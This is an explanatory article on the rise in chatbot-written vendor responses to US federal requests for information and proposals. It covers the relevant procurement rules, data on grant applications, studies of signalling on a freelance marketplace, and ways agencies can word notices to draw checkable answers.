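# AI-generated responses to US federal requests for information and proposals

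## How agencies ask vendors for information and offers, and what was reported in October 2026

US federal agencies make large or complicated purchases from private companies mostly in writing. An agency publishes a notice, companies answer it, and officials read the answers. In a request for information (RFI), the agency asks companies what they could supply, but the answers do not by themselves lead to a contract. In a request for proposals (RFP), the agency invites offers that it will evaluate and may accept as a contract. A company that answers either one is a vendor, and a vendor that submits a proposal is also an offeror.

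In October 2026 Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the Department of Transportation, told a conference that requests which once drew perhaps 10 responses now draw 500, because vendors use chatbots to write their responses. How much trouble this causes depends a good deal on the kind of notice the agency published, because the duties for handling responses differ greatly from one kind to another.

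Those duties come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, which is partway through a rewrite. Since 2025 the FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of it, has issued shorter replacement text part by part. According to the FAQ page of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, agencies adopt this text through "class deviations" (agency-wide departures from the codified rules) and use it until formal rulemaking is complete. The FAR Council's *You Said, We Did*, a running summary of that rulemaking, lists proposed rules for the parts on market research and on negotiated purchases. Many rules therefore have two wordings in use at once, though the two mostly agree on RFIs and RFPs.

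### One purchase, from need to contract

Staff at an agency that wants software to plan bridge inspections might know roughly what it should do but have little idea what exists. They would start with market research, which an agency does before buying to learn what is on the market and who can supply it. Part 10 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* requires agencies to do this before they draw up new requirements documents and before they invite offers above the dollar threshold for small purchases.

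The agency must use this research to answer several questions in order. It first asks whether a commercial product on an existing governmentwide contract would meet its need and, if not, whether it could change the requirement so that one would. It then asks whether another source sells a suitable commercial product, or whether a supplier could modify one. Only then does it consider whether nothing but a "nondevelopmental item" will do, which is roughly something already developed for government users. Part 10 also forbids agencies to ask potential suppliers for more than the minimum information these decisions need, so the invented agency should not be asking for forty-page essays at this stage.

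An agency can talk to companies at conferences, in one-on-one meetings or on site visits, and it can publish a request for information (RFI). The RFI has no required format. An agency that wants help planning bridge inspections, for example, might ask what products exist, what they cost, how long installation takes and whether any of them works with its bridge records. The contracting officer, the federal employee with legal authority to sign a contract for the government, normally logs the responses and passes them to the officials who will use them, mostly the program staff and their technical experts. These officials want to learn what the market offers and often to check their own draft requirements, because a requirement that six vendors call unrealistic probably is.

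A sources-sought notice is similar to an RFI but has a narrower purpose. The agency describes the work and asks firms that could do it to identify themselves, usually with their size and some relevant experience. The contracting officer and the agency's small-business specialists use the answers to judge how much competition to expect and whether enough capable small firms exist for the agency to reserve the purchase for them. Agencies use the two labels loosely, and many notices serve both purposes.

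Many purchases never reach an RFP. If the research turns up a good product on an existing contract, the agency can order it. The *Contracting Cone*, a Defense Acquisition University (DAU) guide for military buyers, says negotiated purchasing under FAR Part 15 is for needs that existing contracts or simpler methods would not meet better. Complex software is often bought this way, so suppose the invented agency uses negotiated purchasing. The agency may release a draft RFP for comment before the final one.

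The RFP must state the government's requirements, the contract terms it expects to apply, what each proposal must contain, and the factors the agency will use to judge proposals, with their relative importance. The *FAR Part 15 crosswalk*, a comparison of the old and new wording by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows the extent of the agency's freedom to choose those factors. The agency must consider quality in some form and, with narrow exceptions, price. It must also consider past performance unless the contracting officer records why that would be inappropriate. It can pay more for a better proposal, take the cheapest acceptable one, or decide in advance to buy the technically best proposal at any fair price.

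The agency then begins source selection, in which it evaluates the proposals and chooses a winner. A team of evaluators reads the proposals, and one official, the source selection authority, makes the choice. In ordinary purchases, this official is the contracting officer. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the source selection authority, among other duties, to consider the recommendations of any advisory panel and pick the proposal that offers the government the best value. The agency may also ask offerors for clarifications. *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15*, a job aid for contracting officers, distinguishes these from negotiations and says they can happen at any time during source selection. The contracting officer signs a contract with the winner and notifies the losers, who can ask for an explanation or file a bid protest, which is a formal challenge to the solicitation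 or the award.

### What the agency owes each response

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.2* (2025), a response to an RFI is not an offer, and the government cannot accept it to form a binding contract. The overhauled text in the Crowell & Moring comparison also requires every RFI to state that the government does not intend to award a contract based on the RFI or pay for responses, and that it will treat responses as information only.

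A response to an RFI does not win a contract, and the rules on RFIs do not require the agency to score it, rank it or reply to it. Under those rules, an official may skim a response and set it aside if it contains no product. The agency must still protect the contents of every response, even a worthless one, from unauthorised disclosure. It must also document its market research in a way that suits the size and complexity of the purchase.

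The FAR also allows an "advisory multistep process", in which the agency publishes a notice, invites firms to submit some information about themselves and tells each one whether it looks like a viable competitor. To a vendor, this can look much like an RFI, but the agency must evaluate every response against the criteria in the notice and advise every respondent in writing. It must also give firms it considers unlikely competitors the general basis for that opinion. Those firms may still submit proposals, so an agency with 500 respondents would have to evaluate and write to all 500 without being able to stop any of them from competing.

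Agencies normally have a heavier duty when they review proposals. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* requires them to evaluate competitive proposals and assess their relative qualities "solely on the factors and subfactors specified in the solicitation". Evaluators must also record in the contract file the strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks behind their judgement. According to DAU's summary, agencies still evaluate proposals on the stated factors under the overhauled Part 15. An evaluator therefore cannot dismiss a proposal just because it sounds like a chatbot wrote it. If the text lacks substance, the evaluator must document where it falls short on a factor stated in the RFP.

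Under the rules, I think a flood of AI-generated responses matters for requests for information as well as RFPs, because skimming the responses has drawbacks too.

If the hypothetical agency overlooks a ready-made product on page 9 of the 340th response, it may write an RFP for custom software it never needed. It may also fail to reserve the purchase for small firms if it overlooks the ones that could do the work. Overlooking an RFI response also leaves little evidence, whereas a vendor whose proposal loses can ask for an explanation and protest.

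### The remarks of 14 October 2026

Chaudhry, who advises the Transportation Department on AI, autonomy and national security, spoke at the SAP Public Sector Summit in Washington on 14 October 2026. The government-technology outlet FedScoop reported his remarks the next day in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026). "We used to get maybe 10 responses to an RFI or RFP," Chaudhry said. He said the number was now 500 "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us."

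He said everybody in government was "getting overwhelmed by qualitative information". He presumably meant prose, which someone has to read, rather than prices or quantities that a spreadsheet can sort. He called the volume "a whole-of-government problem" and said that "whole-of-government teams" were working on it.

Chaudhry's remarks were a few sentences spoken on stage, and they support less than the headline might suggest. His "maybe" indicates that the figure of 10 was a recollection. He named no particular notice or period, and his remarks don't establish whether 500 responses is typical. He also grouped RFIs and RFPs together, although agencies must treat the responses very differently. Officials can skim 500 RFI responses, which are a nuisance, but 500 proposals could occupy an evaluation team for months. FedScoop's summary refers to responses to "market research inquiries", which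 suggests RFIs, but the quoted words cover both.

The starting figure of 10 does not hold for every RFI either. In May 2024 the department's infrastructure research agency published an RFI on AI in transportation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *AI in Transportation RFI Summary* (2024) reports 95 responses, from public agencies, industry, labour and nonprofits. The agency was asking a policy question that anyone could answer, not taking the first step in a purchase, so the higher count does not contradict Chaudhry. But a count of responses is hard to interpret without knowing what the agency asked and whom it asked.

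Chaudhry gave the same cause in an interview summarised in GovCIO Media's *DOT Advisor*, where he described AI as enabling contractors to respond to more solicitations, but this isn't independent confirmation. Wilkinson cites two documents that better support Chaudhry's claim that the worry extends beyond his department, though neither confirms his numbers: an RFI in which Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked industry how to tell real capability from generated text, and a Defense Department notice that AI may help review proposals.

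Wilkinson's report does not name the teams, list their members or agencies, or give their mandate, deadline or expected output. They could be a formal task force or a few officials who compare notes. The White House budget office, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Transportation Department do not seem to have announced anything further about the teams by early December 2026, though agencies often don't announce internal working groups.

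Two other developments that autumn are easy to confuse with this effort. The first is an AI acquisition policy issued by GSA, which runs many of the government's shared contracts. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported it on 1 October, two weeks before Chaudhry spoke. The policy appears to concern the AI that the government buys, not the AI that vendors use to write their responses. The second is a set of calls for a federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI when they evaluate bids, which Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 October. No such rule existed at that date.

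### AI slop, assisted writing and 500 invented responses

The phrase "AI slop" appears in FedScoop's headline but not in its quotations from Chaudhry. It means machine-written text that someone produces in bulk with little thought or checking, so a carefully prepared response isn't slop even if a machine wrote most of it. For example, a vendor that has planned bridge inspections for years may have a chatbot turn an engineer's notes into readable English, then check every figure and submit an accurate, specific response. It would be a mistake to discard that response because it is largely machine-written.

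Picture two answers to the invented bridge-inspection notice. One vendor names its product, two highway authorities that use it, the price per user and a type of bridge record that the product cannot read. The other vendor pastes the notice into a chatbot and sends back four pages on its commitment to safe, modern and data-driven infrastructure, most of it the agency's own requirements in warmer language. Both texts are fluent and both may have come from the same chatbot. Only one contains anything the agency did not already know. (People could write the empty kind by hand long before chatbots, just not as quickly.)

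How a vendor wrote its response doesn't reliably show whether it can do the work the agency is buying. A capable firm in a hurry may send slop, while a firm with no relevant experience may send something careful and well edited.

Suppose the invented notice draws 500 responses, 20 of them from firms able to do the work. The 500 is based on Chaudhry's figure. The 20 is made up, and no agency has published a count like it. All 20 capable firms may have used AI, and some of the other 480 may not have.

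If the notice was an RFI and one official spends 15 minutes on each response, reading them all takes 125 hours, or about three working weeks. Ten responses would have taken an afternoon. The official could lawfully read only a sample, but only 4% of the responses come from capable firms. A random sample of ten would include none of them about two-thirds of the time, and the official would have to read 24 responses on average to find the first.

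If the notice was an RFP, the agency cannot evaluate only a sample of the proposals. Suppose three evaluators each spend four hours on every proposal, a modest amount for a complex purchase. Ten proposals would take 120 hours of staff time, while 500 would take 6,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Of those 6,000 hours, 5,760 would be spent on the 480 proposals from firms that cannot do the job.

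## How many more responses arrive, and why

Chaudhry's figures imply a fiftyfold increase in responses. An acquisition team at the Department of Commerce cites an increase of only 40%, which would turn 10 responses into 14. Most agencies could handle four extra responses without changing anything, so the size of the problem depends heavily on which figure is more accurate.

### Two federal figures

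The 40% figure appears in the Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting*, a short guide to asking vendors about their use of AI. The guide comes from The LAB, a team in the department that advises on new ways of buying. The LAB writes that "some agencies" in a 2024 survey found a 40% increase in proposals, which it attributes to AI tools, and that nearly 90% of them were non-compliant.

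The LAB does not say who ran the survey, how many agencies it covered, what the questions were or what method of counting was used. The guide links to a page on AI in proposals from ProposalHelper, a company that helps vendors write them, so the figures may come from there. The survey's design does not seem to be public.

Even if accurate, the figures are ambiguous. "Some agencies" presumably excludes those that saw no increase, and the 90% could refer to all proposals or only the additional ones. Suppose an agency used to receive 100 proposals and now receives 140. If 90% of all 140 are non-compliant, only 14 are compliant, which would mean that most of the original 100 were already non-compliant or that AI has made the regular bidders' proposals much worse. If 90% of the additional 40 are non-compliant, the agency has gained four compliant proposals and 36 non-compliant ones. The second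 reading is more plausible, but The LAB's wording allows both. "Non-compliant" could also mean anything from an empty proposal to a good one with a missing form.

The LAB adds that it has seen "similar evidence" in the many projects it has advised on. This is first-hand evidence from people who see many purchases, so it deserves some weight, but the LAB gives no count. The LAB also encourages agencies to buy in phases, so its projects may include an unusual number of purchases that are easy to enter.

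The 40% and the fiftyfold increase could both be right. The survey dates from 2024 and concerns proposals, while Chaudhry's remarks came about two years later and covered RFIs too. A modest average increase can also include a few notices that drew enormous numbers of responses. Chaudhry's field has many new companies looking for customers, so an RFI about AI software would probably draw more responses now than five years ago even if every vendor still wrote by hand. A count from one agency's files, covering similar notices over several years, would be better evidence than either figure.

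### The 57% rise in grant applications

Research funders have better records because they run the same competitions year after year and count the applications. Their applicants have access to the same chatbots as federal vendors.

Smith (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds* that, according to a newsletter from the academic publisher Elsevier, grant applications had risen by an average of 57% since 2022. The newsletter linked the rise to AI and cited a "multinational European study". The figure almost certainly comes from an analysis that Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) published in *Nature* in April 2026.

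RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* covers twelve funders in six countries, which reported 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025 than in 2022. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) lists some of the funders as being in Australia, Canada and China.

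Elsevier also expressed more certainty about the cause in its newsletter than the researchers did. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, but wrote that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether or how AI use explained the changes.

The timing supports their caution. Applications had grown 17% by 2024 and 57% by 2025, so they rose by about a third in 2025 alone. Chatbots improved that year, but the United States also cut science funding and the EU began recruiting researchers from abroad under the slogan "Choose Europe". Agence Europe's *EU research grants attract a record 17,058 applications from scientists worldwide* (2025) reports that applications for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose 64.6% from the year before, to 17,058, and that the European Commission credited its campaign. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are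 set to dip below 10%* calls this the likely explanation but adds that nobody can be sure.

The campaign cannot explain the whole increase, though. Fellowship applications rose 142% in three years and 64.6% in the last of them, so they must have risen by about 47% between 2022 and 2024, before the campaign. Applications for the European Research Council's grants for senior scientists show a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* reports 3,329 proposals, a rise of 31%, or roughly 790 more than the year before. Applicants from outside the EU increased from 44 to 164, which accounts for only about 15% of that rise.

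Scarce money is another possible cause. VUB TechTransfer's *The numbers tell the story*, from a Brussels university's research office, names AI tools and tougher competition for national grants as the two main reasons for rising EU applications. Science|Business' *High demand means that only 2.8% of applicants will receive ARPA-style European funding* describes a 2026 call with 709 proposals for 20 grants. Researchers facing those odds have good reason to apply elsewhere too, which can make other grants more competitive.

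American evidence is more limited. Smith reports that the early-career applicant pool at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, grew by 11% in 2025. According to a Colorado School of Mines guide to agency rules, NIH limited how many applications each lead researcher can submit, partly because AI was enabling researchers to produce too many.

The grants figures make it more plausible that AI has increased the number of federal responses, but they don't support a fiftyfold increase. The extra grant applications also seem to be better than the extra federal responses. According to Times Higher Education, only 5% of grant applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Research funders mainly worry about getting too many good applications, while The LAB complains of bad responses. One likely reason is that most grant applicants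 are trained researchers with university support, while almost any company can answer an open notice.

Companies that apply for research money resemble federal vendors more closely. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, covers every company that applied to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. By the end of 2024, about 40% of proposal abstracts contained text that a language model had modified. Younger and less innovative firms used the models more, as did firms in countries where fewer people speak English well.

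Proposals that relied heavily on generated text received lower scores. But when the researchers compared repeated submissions of the same proposal, they found no sign that switching to AI had lowered their scores. The low scores seem to be due more to who used AI heavily than to its effect on their writing. Similarly, chatbots may lower the average quality of federal responses by bringing in mostly weaker vendors, even if they don't make any individual vendor's response worse.

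### What a reply costs to write and to read

A vendor will normally answer a notice if the likely benefit exceeds the cost of answering. As an invented example, suppose a reply takes $5,000 of staff time and winning the contract would earn the vendor $200,000. Replying pays if the vendor's chance of winning is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $200,000 is $5,000. If a chatbot cuts the cost of the reply to $50, replying pays above 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. A software company that has never worked on bridges would sensibly ignore the invented bridge-inspection notice if a reply cost $5,000, but answer it if a reply cost $50.

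The same calculation gives a rough limit on the number of competitors. If all vendors had an equal chance of winning, 40 could afford to reply at $5,000 each, or 4,000 at $50 each. So 500 responses are possible even if every vendor is sensible and honest.

The $5,000 is a reasonable guess for a simple proposal. *The Future of Proposal Writing*, a brochure from Unanet, which sells software to contractors, appears to estimate 30 to 50 hours of drafting for a simple RFP and 70 to 100 for a complex one. At $100 an hour, 50 hours comes to $5,000. The brochure estimates only 3 to 5 hours for an RFI, or $300 to $500 at the same rate.

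A thorough answer to an RFI can take much longer than that. *Procurement Invented AI Decades Ago. It's Called an RFI* (Locke, 2026) describes a request from a local air-quality agency in California that wanted a new website. The agency asked for prices for two designs, three cost estimates for moving the old content and a five-year projection of total cost. It also said it could reuse anything in the responses without credit. Locke, who runs a web-development firm, estimates that an honest answer takes weeks of unpaid work.

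A chatbot can save some of those weeks, but someone still has to find out what the old website contains before they can price the move. A vendor willing to make up a plausible price can skip that work and finish in minutes. Chatbots have therefore cut the time needed for an empty response much more than the time needed for a good one.

An RFI also awards no contract. The vendor hopes that its response will make it known to the agency or steer the later RFP towards its product, and so improve its chance of winning a contract that the agency may never offer. This is often a poor bet when a response costs $5,000, but a $50 response covers its cost if it raises the vendor's chance of winning a contract worth $200,000 to it by just 0.025 percentage points.

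The agency's costs move in the opposite direction. The table below is based on the assumptions that an official spends 45 minutes reading each response with some care, instead of skimming it for 15 minutes as described earlier, and that the official's time costs $80 an hour.

| Invented example | Expensive replies | Cheap replies |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cost per reply | $5,000 | $50 |
| Chance of winning above which a reply pays | 2.5% | 0.025% |
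| Number of replies | 10 | 500 |
| All vendors' costs together | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Agency's reading time | 7.5 hours | 375 hours |
| Agency's reading cost | $600 | $30,000 |

In this example, the vendors together spend half as much as before, while the agency spends 50 times as much. Each cheap reply costs the vendor $50 to write and the agency $60 to read. Rees made the same point about grants in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*: "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero."

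The sums leave out a vendor's reputation. Winning the Business' *Navigating the AI Era of Competitive US GovCon* reports that, according to two former GSA contracting officers, officials forgive an unknown company's first poor proposal but think less of the company if it sends another. This should discourage firms that hope to sell to the same office for years from sending poor responses. It will discourage other firms less, and an official who has skimmed 500 RFI responses is unlikely to remember who sent a particular one.

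### Software that drafts responses

Vendors can use an ordinary chatbot or buy software made for the job. As evidence of that market, Wilkinson mentions products from InspectMind, Nomic and Datagrid that draft RFI responses, but these may be for a different kind of RFI. In construction, an RFI is a contractor's written question to the architect or engineer, usually about something unclear in the drawings, and is unrelated to market research. All three companies appear to sell mainly to builders and designers, and Wilkinson does not say which kind of RFI their software answers.

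Other products do serve federal vendors. AutogenAI promises "more proposals without more headcount" on a sales page titled *Why AI is the competitive edge in federal and defense RFPs*. Deltek, which sells business software to government contractors, offers a tool that turns an RFP into an outline. The company also warns in its marketing of "rising bid volume", to which such tools presumably contribute.

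An executive quoted in City AM's *AI helps drive win rates with written proposals*, a promotional article, claimed that AutogenAI doubles the number of proposals its customers submit. Even if that were true and every existing vendor bought the software, ten responses would become only 20. For an agency to receive 500, hundreds of firms that had never replied before would have to respond, and an ordinary chatbot is probably enough to get them to do so. Deloitte's *Generative AI to transform government procurement* similarly forecasts that easier writing could help smaller and newer vendors compete while leaving officials with more proposals to review.

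### When a long document no longer shows serious interest

When a proposal took 50 hours to write, an official could infer from its arrival that the vendor thought it had a decent chance. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market. The signal works only if good candidates can send it with less effort than poor ones, so that poor ones don't bother. A firm that plans bridge inspections can write a specific proposal largely from its own files, while an outsider would have to learn the subject first. If a chatbot can write a specific proposal for either of them in a minute, the official can no longer tell them apart this way.

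Two studies have measured what happened to this signal in another market, Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written pitch.

Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examined about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each pitch on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post. Pitches that applicants had copied almost word for word from their earlier applications got no credit for being tailored to the job.

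Before ChatGPT, a pitch that was one standard deviation better on this measure improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had good reason to value better pitches, because the freelancers who wrote them had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored pitch fell sharply, and the freelancers they hired were no longer more likely to finish the job if they had written a good pitch.

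In the same data, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. The number of applicants grew by 46% and the number of applications per person by 23%, so newcomers seem to account for more of the increase than regulars applying more often. People who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before and 21% afterwards. Galdin and Silbert don't attribute the whole increase to AI, and there were also fewer jobs to apply for. But the increase came even though applying already took only a couple of minutes before chatbots.

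Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written pitches carried no information at all. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because they had little to go on but price and able people tended to charge more. These are simulated effects of an extreme case, not observed ones. The employers were also slightly better off, because lower wages made up for worse workers. An agency could not count on lower prices to make up for worse work, since a failed bridge-inspection system would cost far more than a bad $200 coding job.

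In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same site, Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave many paying members a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job post. Cui and colleagues measured how closely each letter's vocabulary matched the post, using 5.8 million applications from the months before and after. For people who used the button, the match improved by 1.3 standard deviations. Those who had previously written generic letters gained the most, which narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants.

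Employers noticed quickly, and the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the button, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. An applicant who still spent an hour on a letter therefore lost much of the benefit. Employers relied more on an applicant's record on the site, and the correlation between that record and a reply rose by 22%.

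Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired, how many jobs were finished or what the jobs paid. This is in slight tension with the simulated damage in the other study but does not contradict it, because the button did not make letters worthless and these totals could stay level while different people got the jobs. A stronger general chatbot was released a month before the button, which makes the button's effect harder to isolate. Both studies also draw on the same website, so they are less independent than they might appear.

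The loss is probably more awkward for agencies than for private employers hiring freelancers. A private employer can stop trusting cover letters, but federal evaluators must stick to the solicitation's factors, which often reward a detailed written plan. Agencies could shift towards track records, since past performance is usually a factor anyway, but this favours established contractors over the small and new firms that agencies say they want. Some professional proposal writers already see the change. In *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?*, Gamis (2026) described written proposals as becoming "the minimum expectation, not the competitive advantage".

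### Short first submissions and smaller staffs

In the same guide, the LAB blames phased purchases as well as AI. In these purchases, a short first submission often decides who continues. The LAB writes that agencies' increased use of them "has led to an overwhelming increase" in low-rated submissions. Many firms send something quick just to be included.

This could produce a flood of replies even without AI. Suppose a three-page first submission takes four hours to write, at $100 an hour. It costs $400, so with the same $200,000 at stake, replying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 0.2%, or one in 500. By this rough estimate, which ignores the cost of later phases, 500 equally matched vendors could afford to reply by hand.

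Short submissions and chatbots probably reinforce each other, since chatbot writing is most convincing in documents of about three pages. An agency could partly separate the two effects by comparing notices that have always asked for short responses with ones that have always asked for long ones. If responses to both have grown since 2022, the change in format can't explain all of the growth.

Staff cuts increase the work per person without increasing the number of responses. The 375 hours in the table come to 75 hours each for a team of five and nearly 190 each for a team of two. Officials who say they are overwhelmed may have more responses, fewer staff or both.

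Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, said of keeping a person involved in AI tasks that "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about running IT systems, so the remark shows a general shortage of people but doesn't establish that fewer of them are reading proposals. Budget cuts could also increase the number of responses if contractors that have lost work start responding to notices they would once have ignored. That is plausible, but showing it would require data on individual firms.

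### What an agency should count

Even without a settled national figure, an agency can see how its own response numbers have changed by comparing several recent notices with similar ones from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The notices should be of the same type, cover the same sort of product, and have about the same page limit and time to reply.

The agency should first count the responses to RFIs and RFPs separately, then count the distinct firms that sent them, treating a company's subsidiaries and trading names as one firm. If the invented notice drew 500 responses from 490 firms, new entrants would be the main cause of the increase. If only 60 firms sent those 500, a few vendors would be sending the same thing repeatedly, which is much easier to fix.

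For RFPs, the agency should record how many proposals complied with the instructions and why the others did not. The reasons matter because a missing signature is a very different failure from a missing product. An RFI has fewer formal requirements, so the share of responses that answered the questions is a better measure there. Neither measure shows how many firms can do the work. In the invented example, only 20 of the 500 can do it, but 300 might follow every instruction.

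Software can easily count near-duplicates by comparing the wording of every pair of responses (124,750 pairs for 500 responses), using the same basic method that Cui and colleagues used on cover letters. The agency should first remove any text that vendors copied from the notice, or all the responses will look related. It should also check the matches by hand, because two honest resellers of the same product may both have pasted in the manufacturer's description.

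Finally, officials should log the hours they spend reading and how many people share the work. Few agencies are likely to have these figures for past years, so they may have to estimate them from calendars and memory. If responses have doubled but the hours per official have quadrupled, the agency also has fewer people reading, and a shorter RFP will solve only part of its problem.

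## Writing a request that draws fewer empty responses

Several choices an agency makes before publishing a notice affect how many responses arrive and how long each one takes to read. Chatbots let vendors write empty responses with very little effort, so asking for longer responses will deter few careless vendors. Agencies do better to ask for facts that a capable firm already has on file and that any other firm would have to invent.

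### Whether to publish an open RFI

The agency may not need an open RFI. Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025) quotes a procurement official, Koses, as saying that the FAR no longer lists research techniques that agencies must use. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the older text, which appears in a comparison by Crowell & Moring, listed RFIs as just one of the techniques that research "may include".

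The FAR Council's *FAR Companion* (2025), a non-binding guide to the overhauled rules, lists ways to study a market without inviting written responses from everyone. Officials can look up what other agencies have bought, read vendors' websites or meet potential offerors one on one. They don't have to meet every one, but they must not promise a company business or share another company's information with it.

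Suppose the invented agency knows eight vendors of bridge-inspection software and calls each for 45 minutes. The calls take six hours, compared with 125 hours to skim 500 responses. An honest vendor spends about an hour and can ask what the agency wants. Unknown firms can't submit chatbot-written responses, but the agency may also miss a good product from a company it has never heard of. The overhauled market research rules, as set out in the Department of Energy's *Part 10- Market Research* (2025), also forbid methods that give particular firms an unfair competitive advantage. The official should therefore include anything important that the eight vendors learned in the later RFP.

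Buying through an existing governmentwide contract, which agencies must consider first anyway, would probably reduce the number of responses further, because only firms on that contract can compete. The drawback is that this would exclude all other firms, however good their products are.

### Questions that a capable firm can answer from its files

An essay question in an RFI would be easy for a chatbot to answer and hard to justify under the minimum-information rule, whose wording the overhaul changed from "should not" to "must not".

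The agency's first draft might contain this question: "Please describe your company's experience with, and approach to, safe and efficient bridge-inspection planning." A generic answer might be "We combine proven expertise with data-driven methods to help infrastructure owners put safety first." Nothing in that answer is wrong, and an official might read two more pages like it before concluding that the vendor has no product.

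To get answers it can check, an agency could write, "Name one or two bridge owners that now use your product to plan inspections. For each, give the contract or order number, the month they started using it, the number of bridges and a person we may call. If there are none, write 'none'."

The generic answer to this is "We have supported numerous infrastructure owners in a wide range of settings", and an official can see in seconds that it names no owner. A capable vendor might name a county highway department and give the order number (4471), the month use began (March 2024), the number of bridges covered (612) and a telephone number. (These details are invented too.) A dishonest vendor could have a chatbot invent a similar entry, but a phone call would probably expose it, and knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime.

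Answering the checkable question takes an honest vendor perhaps 20 minutes, plus a message asking the customer's permission. A chatbot user without a product has to admit that, evade the question or lie. The main drawback for the agency is that a new firm with a good product but no customers must write "none". The agency could let such firms send a link to a working trial version instead.

Even a narrow question can be hard to check. Any careless vendor will answer yes to "Can your product import our bridge records?" The agency can also ask for the page of the user manual that explains the import. A vendor with a product can copy a link to that page, which is much less work than writing a manual for a product that doesn't exist.

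Some facts are more useful at one stage than another:

- **Contract numbers** work in both RFIs and RFPs. Officials can look up federal ones in the public contract data that the *FAR Companion* recommends for market research, though they would have to call a state or private customer. Vendors whose customers insist on secrecy will struggle to answer.
- **Named staff** make more sense in an RFP. An honest vendor has to keep its lead engineer available for months, which is a real cost. A chatbot can produce a name and a CV at once, so the agency should also ask for a signed commitment from the engineer. It may lose small firms that hire only after they win. In an RFI, with no contract to staff, names probably exceed the minimum the agency may ask for.
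- **Prices** carry more weight in an RFP, because the government can accept an offer and hold the vendor to its price. In an RFI, a price for custom work can cost an honest vendor weeks and a chatbot user nothing, as in Locke's website example. The agency could ask for the list price for 200 users for one year, and leave an estimate based on its own records until fewer firms remain.

Fixed forms and word limits mainly save reading time. If an official can check a six-field online form in two minutes, 500 forms take about 17 hours. Honest vendors also save time because they don't have to design a brochure. But a chatbot can easily fill in a form, so the agency may get more empty responses, and it won't learn about anything it didn't think to ask. An optional 100-word box for "anything we have missed" would capture some of the missing information.

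A limit of 150 words per answer takes a chatbot user no extra effort to meet, while an honest vendor has to decide which details to cut. The limit gives the official less padding to read, but short answers are harder to tell apart, so it works best on questions that ask for checkable facts.

### Deadlines and eligibility conditions

An agency that cut its response period from four weeks to one would probably lose careful responses first. The *FAR Companion* points out that firms may need extra time to get corporate approval before they send an agency confidential information. A vendor using a chatbot can reply the same afternoon. The agency should therefore shorten its questions rather than its response period.

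Deadlines may also become less strict. The FAR Council has proposed a rule that would let contracting officers accept a late proposal if doing so was in the government's best interest and would not unduly delay the award. The change could save a good proposal that arrived an hour late, but officials would also have to decide whether to accept each late one.

Eligibility conditions can do more to discourage unsuitable firms from answering an RFP. According to the *FAR Companion*, an agency may set special standards when the work needs unusual expertise or facilities. It must state them in the solicitation and have a proper justification for any standard that only one firm could meet.

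The invented agency might require that at least one owner of 200 or more bridges already uses the product. An established vendor can easily show this, while a firm with no product would have to lie to respond. But the requirement would also shut out new firms with good products, and one of them might protest that it was unnecessary. Research funders face a similar trade-off. Smith reports Elsevier's view that judging applicants by their track record tends to reinforce existing structures.

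An agency also can't use these standards to dismiss small firms quickly. Under the FAR Council's overhauled Part 19, a contracting officer who decides that a small firm in line for the contract is not "responsible" (roughly, not able and fit to do the work) must refer the firm to the Small Business Administration (SBA). The SBA can then certify the firm as competent, which allows it to win the contract.

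Some current federal policy is likely to increase the number of responses. The FAR Council has proposed to drop more than half of the information that firms must provide to register as federal vendors, partly to encourage new vendors. The *FAR Companion* also suggests advertising notices on social media. These steps are reasonable when there are too few bidders, but they would not help an agency that already has 500 responses. The *Companion*'s advice to write notices in plain language is more useful for such an agency, because an honest firm that understands the work can see sooner that it isn't suitable.

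### Buying in two phases

In a down-select, vendors send a short first submission and the agency chooses which ones write a full proposal. The *FAR Companion* recommends this for orders under existing contracts and notes its usefulness for RFPs as well. Most vendors have less to write, and evaluators can spend their time on the strongest firms.

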